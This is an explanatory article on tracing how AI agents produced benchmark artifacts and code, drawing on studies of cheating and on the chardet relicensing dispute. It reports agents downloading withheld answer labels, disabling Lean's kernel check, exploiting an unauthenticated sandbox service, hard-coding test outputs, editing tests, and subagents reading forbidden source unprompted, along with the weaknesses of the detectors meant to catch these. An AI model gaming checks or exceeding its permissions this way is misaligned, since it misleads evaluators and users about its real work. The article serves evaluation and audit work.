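# Reconstructing how an AI agent produced an artifact from its process traces

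## What an investigator is trying to establish

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a file editor or a browser. It delivers an artifact, such as a program, a patch (a set of changes to existing code), a proof, a data file or a report. An investigator uses the artifact and any surviving records of the work to reconstruct the steps that produced it, usually to find out whether the agent did the work itself, copied it, or took a shortcut that the task ruled out. People who run benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, often ask this question, but it also comes up in disputes over copied code and after security incidents.

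An artifact may not show how the agent produced it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a system for recording evaluation runs, describes two runs on the same task from Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of difficult computer work. In this entity resolution task, the agent had to decide which of a telecom company's messy billing records belonged to the same customer and write the groups to a file. In one run, the agent built a program that worked out the groups from the supplied records. In the other, it found the task's public repository online, downloaded the correct groups, which the benchmark meant to keep for grading, and rewrote them in the required format. The copied file passed all ten automatic tests, and both runs earned full reward.

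The copied file had the right name, format and contents. As Zheng and colleagues point out, even a perfect comparison with the correct answers cannot distinguish inference from copying. The file lacks a record of its provenance, the chain of sources and operations from which the agent made it. A correct cluster file is compatible with at least two histories, and the grader could not tell which had occurred.

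### What happens in an agent run

A run begins when the harness, the software around the model, gives the model instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's files. The harness carries out the command and returns the output, the model reads it and makes another call, and so on until the model stops or time runs out. The trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs, along with the reasoning the model wrote while deciding what to do, if it was saved. A run also leaves traces outside the trajectory, such as intermediate files, version history, caches, logs and session records.

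On a benchmark, a grader then scores the artifact. The grader may be a set of tests, a script or another model. Terminal-Bench copies the artifact from the agent's container (an isolated software environment) to a separate one where the grader runs, which makes it much harder for the agent to tamper with the scoring. This did not stop the copied clusters, because the agent had submitted an ordinary data file in the usual way.

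The agent's closing message is weak evidence of the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, although success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The database entry is part of the state of the world after the run, while the announcement is part of the trajectory. Host machines, networks and graders often keep logs too. These infrastructure records differ from residue because the agent's own environment does not write them.

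Much of the research on how agents get their results uses *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,294 resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model receives the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and must write a patch. The patch counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests that the model does not see, including at least one that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

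Every SWE-bench task already has a published fix. An agent can work out the fix itself or submit a retrieved solution, meaning one it found ready-made online or in the project's version history. The fix may also have been in the model's training data, in which case there is no download for an investigator to find. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this kind of recall in which GPT-5.2, given a task's ID and a fragment of its description, reproduced the developers' fix, including the exact condition it added to the code.

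SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers screened for faults, and SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Both benchmarks are therefore doubtful measures of skill, but the runs are still useful for studying how agents arrive at a passing patch, since that does not require a fair score.

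### Five questions that people run together

The question "Did the agent cheat?" contains at least five others: what the agent did, whether the rules forbade it, whether the attempt succeeded, whether the result depended on it, and whether the agent knew it was cheating. The answer to one may not determine the others, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

An investigator can establish what an agent did, and in what order, without judging whether it was wrong. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs and found GPT-5 attempting a hacking-competition puzzle from the Cybench benchmark. The agent was supposed to break into a system and extract a secret string, the "flag". Instead, it downloaded an online walkthrough, searched the text for the letters that mark that competition's flags, and submitted the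 string it found.

The finding has to concern the particular run, but people often infer what happened in a run from the design of the task. A shortcut can be available to an agent (exposure) without the agent taking it (use). The entity-resolution task exposed its labels to both agents, but only one used them. Zheng and colleagues therefore hold that a leaky task may deserve a warning about its design, but that a run deserves a violation label only when there is evidence that the agent used the forbidden channel.

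Whether the rules forbade the action depends on what counts as the rules. This is fairly easy to settle in the entity-resolution case, because Terminal-Bench lets agents use the open internet but tells them not to look for solutions or hints for the specific task. Other cases are less clear. CAISI at one time gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software a task needed. OpenAI's o3 used that access in a way CAISI had not intended, to read a newer version of the function it was supposed to fix.

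That is still cheating by CAISI's standard. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's 2025 write-up of these cases for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The rules need not explicitly prohibit the action. This definition is close to the usual meaning of reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope for the task or the rules explicitly disallow it, and if the agent also takes it to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definitions will agree on most cases, but where they differ, a finding that the agent cheated is unclear unless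 the investigator names the standard.

An unexpected route can also be a good one. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

Attempts often fail. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found models editing the test files to change the expected outputs or skip failing tests. These edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading. Attempts can also partly succeed. In a case from Zheng and colleagues, an agent had to save its answers to a folder it had no permission to write to. It discovered that a control service for its sandbox (the isolated environment it was running in) accepted commands without a password, and used the service to write a file there with administrator rights. This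 worked, but the grader rejected the file and the run scored zero.

The exploit breached the sandbox but did not earn the agent any points. Zheng and colleagues label the run a violation because they count attempts. An audit that counted only scores obtained by cheating would leave it out. That difference alone could lead two honest audits of the same runs to report quite different totals.

Dependence is harder to establish because it concerns cause. In one run in *BenchShield*, the agent submitted an invalid proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a trusted core program, the kernel, then checks. The submission included a setting that turned off the kernel's check, and the grader accepted it. The agent had also tried to edit saved files from an earlier build, then abandoned the attempt, and the edit never reached the submission. Both steps look like tampering in the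 trajectory, but the result depended on the disabled check and not on the attempted edit.

There the link between action and result is mechanical, and an investigator can trace it. Tracing establishes much less when the shortcut is a piece of information. CAISI saw Anthropic's Opus 4 search a project's version history and find a later change to tests related to the bug it was fixing, although the model didn't open the actual fix in any of the runs that CAISI found. The trajectory establishes that the later change was in the model's context, but not whether the model would have solved the task without it, because that run never took place.

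When many runs are in doubt, how an investigator counts them can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Neither figure is what the model would have scored with the shortcuts closed, because some of the runs with a cheating attempt might have succeeded honestly and others would not have.

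Finally, the investigator asks whether the agent's reasoning, statements or behaviour give grounds to think it knew the action was off limits. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited scoring bugs but, when asked, disavowed cheating and showed that they understood what users wanted. AISI's 2026 tests of newer models gave more mixed results. Some models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which is about as direct as such evidence gets. But when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. CAISI leaves the model's understanding out of its definition, on the grounds that a measurement is just as invalid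 either way.

The agent in the entity-resolution case may have been told to cheat. Terminal-Bench's maintainers run "cheating agents" against their tasks to look for weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues took their Terminal-Bench runs from the maintainers' public checks, and their collection includes both naturally occurring and elicited exploits. They do not say which kind the label download was. The list of downloads could be the same whether the agent was told to cheat or told not to, so anyone drawing conclusions about its character needs the instructions it received as well as the actions it took.

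### The kinds of evidence

No single record answers all five questions. When Zheng and colleagues looked at what their human reviewers had relied on, the sources divided the work between them. The trajectory showed what the agent attempted, and the task's configuration showed whether the environment had given it the opportunity. To learn which attempts could have affected the score, the reviewers needed the grader's source code, and to learn whether an attempt did reach the score they needed the record of the outcome. Investigators outside a benchmark rarely have all of that. What they may have is some part of the following:

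- The finished artifact, which sometimes contains features that only one kind of history would explain, such as test answers written directly into the code.
- Similarity to earlier work, which indicates how much of the artifact matches something the agent could have copied.
- Residue, which can preserve sources and intermediate steps that the final version no longer contains.
- The trajectory, which puts the agent's actions in order and connects what it read to what it wrote next. Trajectories can be very long, so investigators often give them to a model judge, a language model that reads and labels them.
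- Controlled re-runs, which test dependence by closing the shortcut and seeing how often the agent still succeeds.
- The agent's reasoning and its own account of the work, which bear most directly on what it knew, and which may be missing or wrong.
- Infrastructure records, which allow a check on everything else against logs from outside the agent's own environment.

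## What the finished artifact shows by itself

Investigators often have the artifact even when nobody kept the trajectory, and some shortcuts are visible in its text. In code, the plainest is hard-coding, where the program returns the values its tests expect without calculating them. A program may also calculate properly for most inputs but treat the tested ones as special cases, or read the answers from the test file while it runs. Other signs are checks the agent deleted or commented out, edits to the test files, and settings that turn verification off.

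Occasionally the agent even labels the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues describe a task where an agent had to write a program that plans movements for a two-legged robot. The grader simulated those movements using a file of the robot's physical properties. The agent's program included a function that rewrote this file, cutting the robot's mass to almost nothing so that nearly any movement would pass. In a comment, the agent called the result a "checker-friendly near-massless model".

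### A commented-out assertion

CAISI found a less explicit example in a SWE-bench Verified patch by OpenAI's o4-mini. The bug report concerned an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition does not hold. The assertion failed in certain situations because some keys and values overlapped, and the report suggested removing the duplicates. Instead, o4-mini commented out the assertion so that the program would skip it, and the submitted patch passed the tests.

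The patch shows that the check is gone and that nothing removes the duplicates, so the situation the check guarded against can still occur. But a reader can't tell from the patch why o4-mini did this. Programmers sometimes delete an assertion because it is wrong, and such a patch would look much the same. The bug report counts against o4-mini because it had proposed a different repair, so even this simple case can't be judged without the task description. CAISI calls the pattern test overfitting and found it in 5 of 498 tasks, all of them o4-mini's.

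### A proof that switches off its checker

The invalid Lean proof from Terminal-Bench 3.0 is easier to judge. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. How someone produces the expression doesn't much matter, because the kernel checks its type at the end. The agent supplied an expression of the wrong type and added an option to the source file, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that makes Lean skip the kernel's check.

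The grader applied only the patch that the agent was allowed to submit and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the option was in the patch, so the rebuild also skipped the check.

There is almost no innocent reason to submit a proof with this option on. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, uses it as the example of code that "clearly only serves to circumvent the system". An investigator can also test whether the result depended on the option by running the same proof through the kernel. This test needs no record of the agent's run.

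Comparator, a proof checker from the organisation that develops Lean, checks proofs without relying on the results of the agent's own compilation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses it to grade AI attempts at open mathematical problems. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and replays all of it through the kernel. It also checks that the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, since an agent could prove an easier statement that looks similar, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The result still depends on the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator working properly. Comparator checks only whether the proof is valid, so a valid proof that the agent had copied would pass.

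### Hidden tests, edited files and model judges

Most programs have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared three more widely applicable methods on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They made cheating easy. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, an empty solution file, a file of test cases with their answers, and a script that ran the tests, and it could edit all of them. The methods were:

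- **Held-out tests.** The researchers removed 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. Afterwards they ran the solution on these too. A program that has memorised the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.
- **Test-file edit detection.** A program flagged any change to the test cases or the test script, including deletion.
- **A model judge.** A language model read the problem and the final solution, and labelled the solution as reward hacking, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic. A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as solving small inputs properly and printing 0 for all large ones.

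A person then read the 27 submissions that any method had flagged as a possible hack or that GPT-5 had called heuristic even though they passed every test.

Hard-coding was rare on the 145 problems with clear specifications. OpenAI's Codex did it on 0.7% of them, Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI on none. The other nine problems had faulty tests, and Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three, and Gemini CLI on two. One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). That pair is a correct answer, and an agent could hardly pass the test without hard-coding it, even though doing so looks like cheating in the finished program.

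The held-out tests were a poor indicator of cheating. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to one problem passed every hidden test because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. Some of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so an audit of only the passing submissions would have missed them.

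Edit detection raised six alerts, all for Gemini. In five cases the agent had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up. In the sixth it had removed the time limit from the test script. The alerts correctly identified changes to the files, but all six solutions also passed the hidden tests, so none of the changes had earned the agent a passing score.

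Gabor and colleagues still counted Gemini's edit as reward hacking and the deletions as a lesser kind of misbehaviour. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) treats deleting or weakening a test as a violation regardless of the outcome, but allows agents to read the test files.

The judges did best. When GPT-5 judged the Codex and Claude Code submissions, it raised one false alarm and had no known misses on the clear problems, and it had two false alarms and two known misses on the nine faulty problems. These figures are encouraging, but they rest on only 12 real hacks among 308 submissions. The researchers only spot-checked the unflagged submissions, so a hack that got past every method would probably not be counted as a miss. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that other researchers had less success with judges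 on larger codebases.

### Comparing a patch with an expert's

A judge may do better if it can see a real solution. GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing software libraries, uses this approach in a system called HackDetector. A patch succeeds on GSO if it keeps the library working and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. When a patch passes, HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric for telling real improvements from gaming. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, giving a verdict and a reason each time. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the size of the majority is used as a measure of confidence.

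The expert's patch shows the judge roughly where the speedup should come from. One expert made the exponential function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, faster by adding proper routines for 16-bit numbers. GPT-5 instead replaced the public function with one that looked up the answer in a table covering all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. In another case, o3 added a start-up file that made the tests load a different copy of NumPy from the one o3 was supposed to improve.

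GSO's developers ran HackDetector on attempts by recent models, including failed ones, and it labelled 30% of them as hacks on average. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. Most of these weren't fast enough to count as successes, and at the 95% threshold the rate fell to between 1% and 5%. That was still enough to move o3 from second to sixth place on the leaderboard.

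These rates depend heavily on the detector, whose error rate is uncertain. The developers tuned it by reading hundreds of the patches it had flagged, which is a good way to find false alarms but doesn't reveal hacks it missed. Taking a vote reduces the errors caused by GPT-5's inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a mistake GPT-5 makes every time.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a check that the row numbers in a list are consecutive, and its patch looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes the new check, and the program then returns the wrong rows. The developers call this a hack. It is a bug, but an engineer in a hurry could have written it, and the patch alone doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 was relying on the tests to miss it.

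Developers also use judges like this during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that read the submitted code and the tests whenever a solution passed, and solutions it classed as successful hacks received no reward.

### The gap on larger programs

Reading the code gets harder as programs grow, which makes hidden tests more attractive. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used them on 30 tasks in which agents build entire programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests cover features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. In the database task, for example, an agent sees separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, and a hidden test may do both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The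 researchers then calculate

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the worst gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

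In one of the most blatant cases, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up its input in the table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The submission is plainly a fake, but it gives a misleading picture of the run because it doesn't show that Codex had earlier written a genuine 7,900-line compiler. That compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

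A large gap can also arise without cheating. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the features did not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare overall.

SpecBench calls its measure the "reward hacking gap", but a gap can appear without reward hacking. The best counterexample, in the paper's appendix, is a C compiler that Claude built under human supervision using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap of 14.5 points can't have come from gaming them. The gap is a good measure of how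 far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but an investigator needs other evidence to explain what caused it.

### When wrong patches pass

Passing the tests may also be weak evidence that the code is correct. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches and ran them against the existing tests. At least one wrong patch passed in 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models, Rajan allowed one attempt per task, and the wrong patch passed in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result. The samples are small, and the 49 tasks come from just two of SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects. Rajan also tested only whether wrong patches can pass, not whether agents normally submit them.

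To see whether weak tests matter in practice, Rajan compared the scores of 134 model submissions on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult, pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher where the tests were weak (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). Rajan infers from this that models do produce wrong patches that pass. That seems likely, but the interval is probably too narrow, because all 134 submissions were scored on the same 14 tasks with weak tests, and anything else that made those tasks easy would have raised nearly all the scores. Weak tests also let honest mistakes through, so the difference doesn't measure how often models cheat.

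Writing more tests does not always help, because the new tests can be wrong too. When Rajan had a model write extra tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. An investigator who trusted them would have accused honest agents. A model judge had read and approved many of these tests, even though some would not run and others required the opposite of what the code was meant to do.

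*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. One agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the submitted patch may break, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test counts only if the patch fails it and the reference solution passes it. A second agent then confirms that the task description asks for the tested behaviour. Yao and colleagues applied this procedure to 4,487 passing submissions from five coding benchmarks and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement.

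That figure combines cheating with ordinary oversights. In one task, the agent's program had to compress saved data, but the official test only compared lengths. The agent wrote code that cut the compressed data short until it passed the comparison, which left a file that nothing could open, and added a comment about forcing it to be smaller. Another patch worked except when a program assigned a list to part of itself. Both patches passed the official tests, but only the first looks like cheating.

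### Correct work by a forbidden route

All these methods check for a fault in the artifact or damage to the tests. The entity-resolution run where the agent downloaded the answers had neither, so hidden tests, edit detection and a judge would all have failed to flag it.

If an agent finds the developers' fix online and submits it unchanged, a judge like HackDetector would be comparing two identical patches and would likely label the agent's patch a real improvement. The text of the patch is suspicious only if it resembles the developers' fix more closely than independent work is likely to.

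## Similarity tests and the question of copying

Programming teachers have long had to judge this kind of resemblance, because students copy each other's homework and disguise the copies. They use software that compares every pair of submissions and ranks the pairs by similarity. In 2024 OpenAI borrowed the idea for MLE-bench, its benchmark of machine-learning competitions, and ran a plagiarism detector on the agents' code to look for solutions taken from published entries. In 2026 the same kind of test became the main evidence in a public dispute over whether an agent had written a new version of a software library or copied the old one.

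### How JPlag compares two programs

JPlag, one of the best-known plagiarism detectors, first converts each program into a string of tokens, which are labels for structural elements such as the start of a loop. In *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (2002), Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, who built it, show that the Java line `int count = 0;` becomes VAR_DEF, ASSIGN, meaning that the program defines a variable and gives it a value. The tokens leave out the name `count` and the value 0, as well as spacing and comments. A student who renames every variable therefore ends up with the same token string.

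JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that the two programs share, marks it as matched, and looks for the longest shared run among the remaining tokens. It repeats this until no shared run reaches a minimum length, which is 12 tokens by default for Python. Without a minimum, almost any two programs would match, since they all contain short sequences such as an assignment followed by a function call.

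The 2002 paper defines the similarity of programs A and B as

average similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| and |B| are their lengths in tokens. JPlag also reports the percentage of each program's tokens that appear in the other, as JPlag's *Report Viewer* page explains. The larger of these two percentages is the maximum similarity. Both programs have the same number of matched tokens, so the larger percentage belongs to the shorter program:

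maximum similarity = matched tokens / min(|A|, |B|).

The two scores are close for programs of similar length but can be far apart when the lengths are very different. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, have an average similarity of 3.30% and a maximum of 80.05%. For both figures to hold, 6.0.0 must be about 47 times as long as 5.2.0 in tokens. Four fifths of the old version has a match in the new one, but the matched part makes up less than 2% of the new one.

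According to Blanchard, chardet's maintainer, the average fell because he had added training infrastructure, while the detection code carried over unchanged. By his count, the total rose from about 41,000 lines to 293,000, with nearly all of the increase in automatically generated language models. Anyone who looked only at the average would think that 6.0.0 was an almost entirely new program, and would be wrong about the detection code.

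Malpohl's *Match ranking*, an old JPlag help page, instead describes the average as the mean of the two programs' percentages. JPlag can't have calculated the chardet figure that way, because the mean of 80.05% and any other percentage is at least 40%. Anyone reporting a "JPlag score" therefore needs to specify which score it is.

### The relicensing of chardet

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires modified versions to carry the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. He wanted chardet in Python's standard library, but the licence had kept it out, and the old design had also become slow. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, produced in five days with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He called it a ground-up rewrite and put it under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions.

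Pilgrim objected within days, and Willison (2026) quotes the exchange in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation of code?* Pilgrim wrote that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, and that calling 7.0.0 a complete rewrite was irrelevant because its makers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". They had not kept the separation required for a clean-room rewrite, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original code works from the specification alone.

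Blanchard agreed that he had not done a clean-room rewrite, since he had worked on the old code for more than a decade. But he replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code is independent, and that he could show that independence by measuring the code directly.

Pilgrim's objection is about how the code came to exist, and Blanchard's measurements are of the finished code, so neither answers the other. Which matters more is partly a legal question, and no court has ruled on a rewrite made with AI. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, commented that nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in 7.0.0, and that he saw no basis for requiring the old licence. Meeker, a lawyer who reviewed the case in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right about copyright. An investigator who wants to know what Claude did has a different question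 to answer, because code can contain no protected material and still draw heavily on the original.

Blanchard measured an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. JPlag found three matches between them, totalling 47 tokens. One pairs two blocks of import statements that import different things, and another pairs two ordinary set-ups for command-line options. The third mistakenly pairs a list of language codes with a series of variables set to `False`. Version 7.0.0 has a single match of 15 tokens with Pilgrim's version 1.0.

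### What each test could have detected

If Claude had reproduced long stretches of the old Python code and renamed the variables, JPlag would very probably have found them, whether the code came from an open file or from the model's memory. The near-zero score is therefore good evidence against the crudest kind of copying, and anyone can check the score by running JPlag on the public releases.

Similarity tests can miss copied code that has been restructured. According to *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025), a disguise works if it breaks the shared runs into pieces shorter than the minimum length the test counts as a match. The paper describes an earlier attack that did this just by inserting statements with no effect, which lowered the similarity between a copy and its source below the average for unrelated student programs. *The relicensing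 of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, where the similarity would be low but most people would agree that the result derived from the original.

JPlag is also a poor test for copied data because it cannot distinguish a table of copied values from any other table of the same shape. In its third match, for example, it treated language codes and the value `False` as the same thing. The statistical models in version 7.0.0 are in binary files, so a comparison of Python source does not test them.

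Blanchard also used Copydetect, which compares fingerprints calculated from short sequences of code and gives results file by file. The highest score for 7.0.0 against 6.0.0 was 59%, for a three-line start-up file like those in nearly every Python package. The old `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py` had a 10% match. Part of this match is the public interface, which Blanchard kept so that existing programs would still work. The rest includes a method of counting zero bytes and a table that pairs encodings, such as `ascii` with `Windows-1252`. He argues that there are a limited number of ways to count zero bytes and that any encoding library would need such a table.

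His remaining test used Git, the system that most programmers use to save successive versions of their code. For each line of a file, the command `git blame` shows which commit (a saved set of changes) last altered the line and who made that commit. By default, it attributes a line moved from another file to the person who moved it. Git's documentation describes options that trace lines further back. With `-M`, the command follows blocks moved or copied within a file if they contain at least 20 letters and digits. With `-C`, it also searches other files changed in the same commit, and using `-C` three times extends the search to files in any earlier commit.

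Blanchard passed `-C` three times. None of the 3,931 lines in 7.0.0 traced back to Pilgrim, whereas 1,207 lines in 6.0.0 did. This test is weaker than JPlag. Git compares the text itself, so renaming a variable can break a match. It also searches only the commits that led up to the version being checked. Claude wrote the new code in an empty repository, so Git could find old lines only if Blanchard had joined the new code to the old history before he ran the command.

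`git blame` doesn't necessarily show who wrote a line, either. It credits all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, who says he did not write the code by hand. In older versions, it would credit Blanchard with any line that Pilgrim wrote and Blanchard later reformatted. Blanchard acknowledges that his counts for those versions may understate Pilgrim's share.

### What the session records add

Blanchard published the records Claude Code had saved of each working session, with a list of every time old chardet source entered the model's context (the text it can see while generating code). On the first day, Claude's subagents (helper agents it starts for parts of a job) tried to list the old project's files, and Blanchard refused permission. His summary mentions three sessions in which subagents read old source, and his detailed log lists five in which some old source entered the context.

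In three of the five cases, Blanchard told Claude to consult particular files that he had written almost entirely himself, such as one that sorts encodings by era. In another, he asked for a speed comparison with older versions, and Claude read an old file to find out how to call them.

The fifth, on 27 February, was more serious. Blanchard had asked for compatibility with some options from version 6.0.0, and the subagents, without being told to, fetched old source from GitHub to see how those options worked. They read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, which contains much of the old program's overall design, including how it chose between its detectors. Blanchard calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

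The timing favours Blanchard, because Claude read the file two days after he had committed the finished detection engine, so the file can't have shaped the engine's original design. The log also doesn't show Claude reading the files that contained the old detectors, state machines and frequency tables. `git blame` attributes 510 of the 567 lines in the file Claude did read to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, although the problem with reformatted lines applies here too.

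The log weakens one of his arguments, however. The subagents extracted a table of encoding names called `LEGACY_MAP` from `universaldetector.py`, and this is very likely the table that Copydetect later matched. Blanchard may be right that someone could compile it independently, but the records suggest that Claude took it from the old file. This may have no legal consequences, since a table of facts may not be protectable and Blanchard may have written it anyway. It still matters to the history of the code, and only the session records could show whether Claude arrived at the table independently or read it in the old source.

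They also correct the impression left by Blanchard's first reply to Pilgrim, in which he said he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". That described the start of the job fairly well, but not the whole job. Within days, Willison noticed from a planning document in the new repository that Claude had looked at one of the old files.

Blanchard chose the tests, ran them and published the logs, and he had an interest in the outcome. This matters more for the logs than for the similarity scores, which others can reproduce. He says he redacted nothing, and the logs are more believable because they include an episode that hurts his case. But an outsider can't tell from the published sessions alone whether there were other sessions.

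### How low a rewrite can score with the original open

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much a score like Blanchard's can prove. They gave coding agents the original code and had them rewrite it. If such rewrites often score low, a low score can't rule out that an agent had access to the original.

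The researchers used six Python projects whose licences, like chardet's, require modified versions to keep the same terms. An agent received a working copy of a project and a prompt to rewrite it, then repaired its version until that version passed a fixed set of tests comparing its output with the original's. The researchers pasted in prompts but never edited the code. On one project, five agents each tried three prompts, which ranged from a line-by-line rewrite to a complete redesign. Three of the agents then followed the complete-redesign prompt three times on each of the six projects, producing 54 more rewrites.

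The first draft of a rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. In a 2002 study of JPlag, most of the volunteers who made disguised copies spent between 7 and 40 minutes on programs that averaged no more than a few hundred lines, and JPlag reliably caught more than 90% of the plagiarised programs. Sağlam and Schmid point out that plagiarism detectors depend on a disguise taking more effort than the assignment itself. With an agent, disguising even a program of several thousand lines takes little effort.

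Of the 54 redesigns, 42 scored below 25% and six scored below 5%. Thirty-four of the 42 also passed the behavioural tests, but these tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so the rewrites may behave differently elsewhere. Differences between repeats of the same project, agent and prompt accounted for 61% of the variance in scores, while the choice of agent accounted for less than 1%. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the three repeats fell on both sides of 25%.

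Anyone who wants a low score could therefore run the agent several times and publish the version with the lowest JPlag score, although Moumoula and colleagues didn't study this. A single published score is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions came before it.

The 25% threshold is the researchers' own choice, and they repeated the analysis at 15% and 30%. Sağlam and Schmid argue that no single threshold suits all sets of programs. The scores also aren't directly comparable with Blanchard's average, because Moumoula and colleagues used the mean of the two programs' percentages. On that measure, chardet 7 would score about 0.7% against version 6.0.0, lower than at least 48 of the 54 redesigns. Blanchard's result therefore still has some value as evidence, because a score that low is unusual for an agent that has the original open throughout. But six redesigns scored below 5%,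 so a very low score doesn't rule out that the agent had the original open.

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for subtler signs of origin by measuring how many of the original's external imports and distinctive details, such as unusual strings, numbers and settings, a rewrite kept. The rewrites kept 54% of the imports and 48% of the details, far more than unrelated projects shared with the original. However, this overlap no longer looks like a trace of copying when the rewrites are compared with programs that do the same job.

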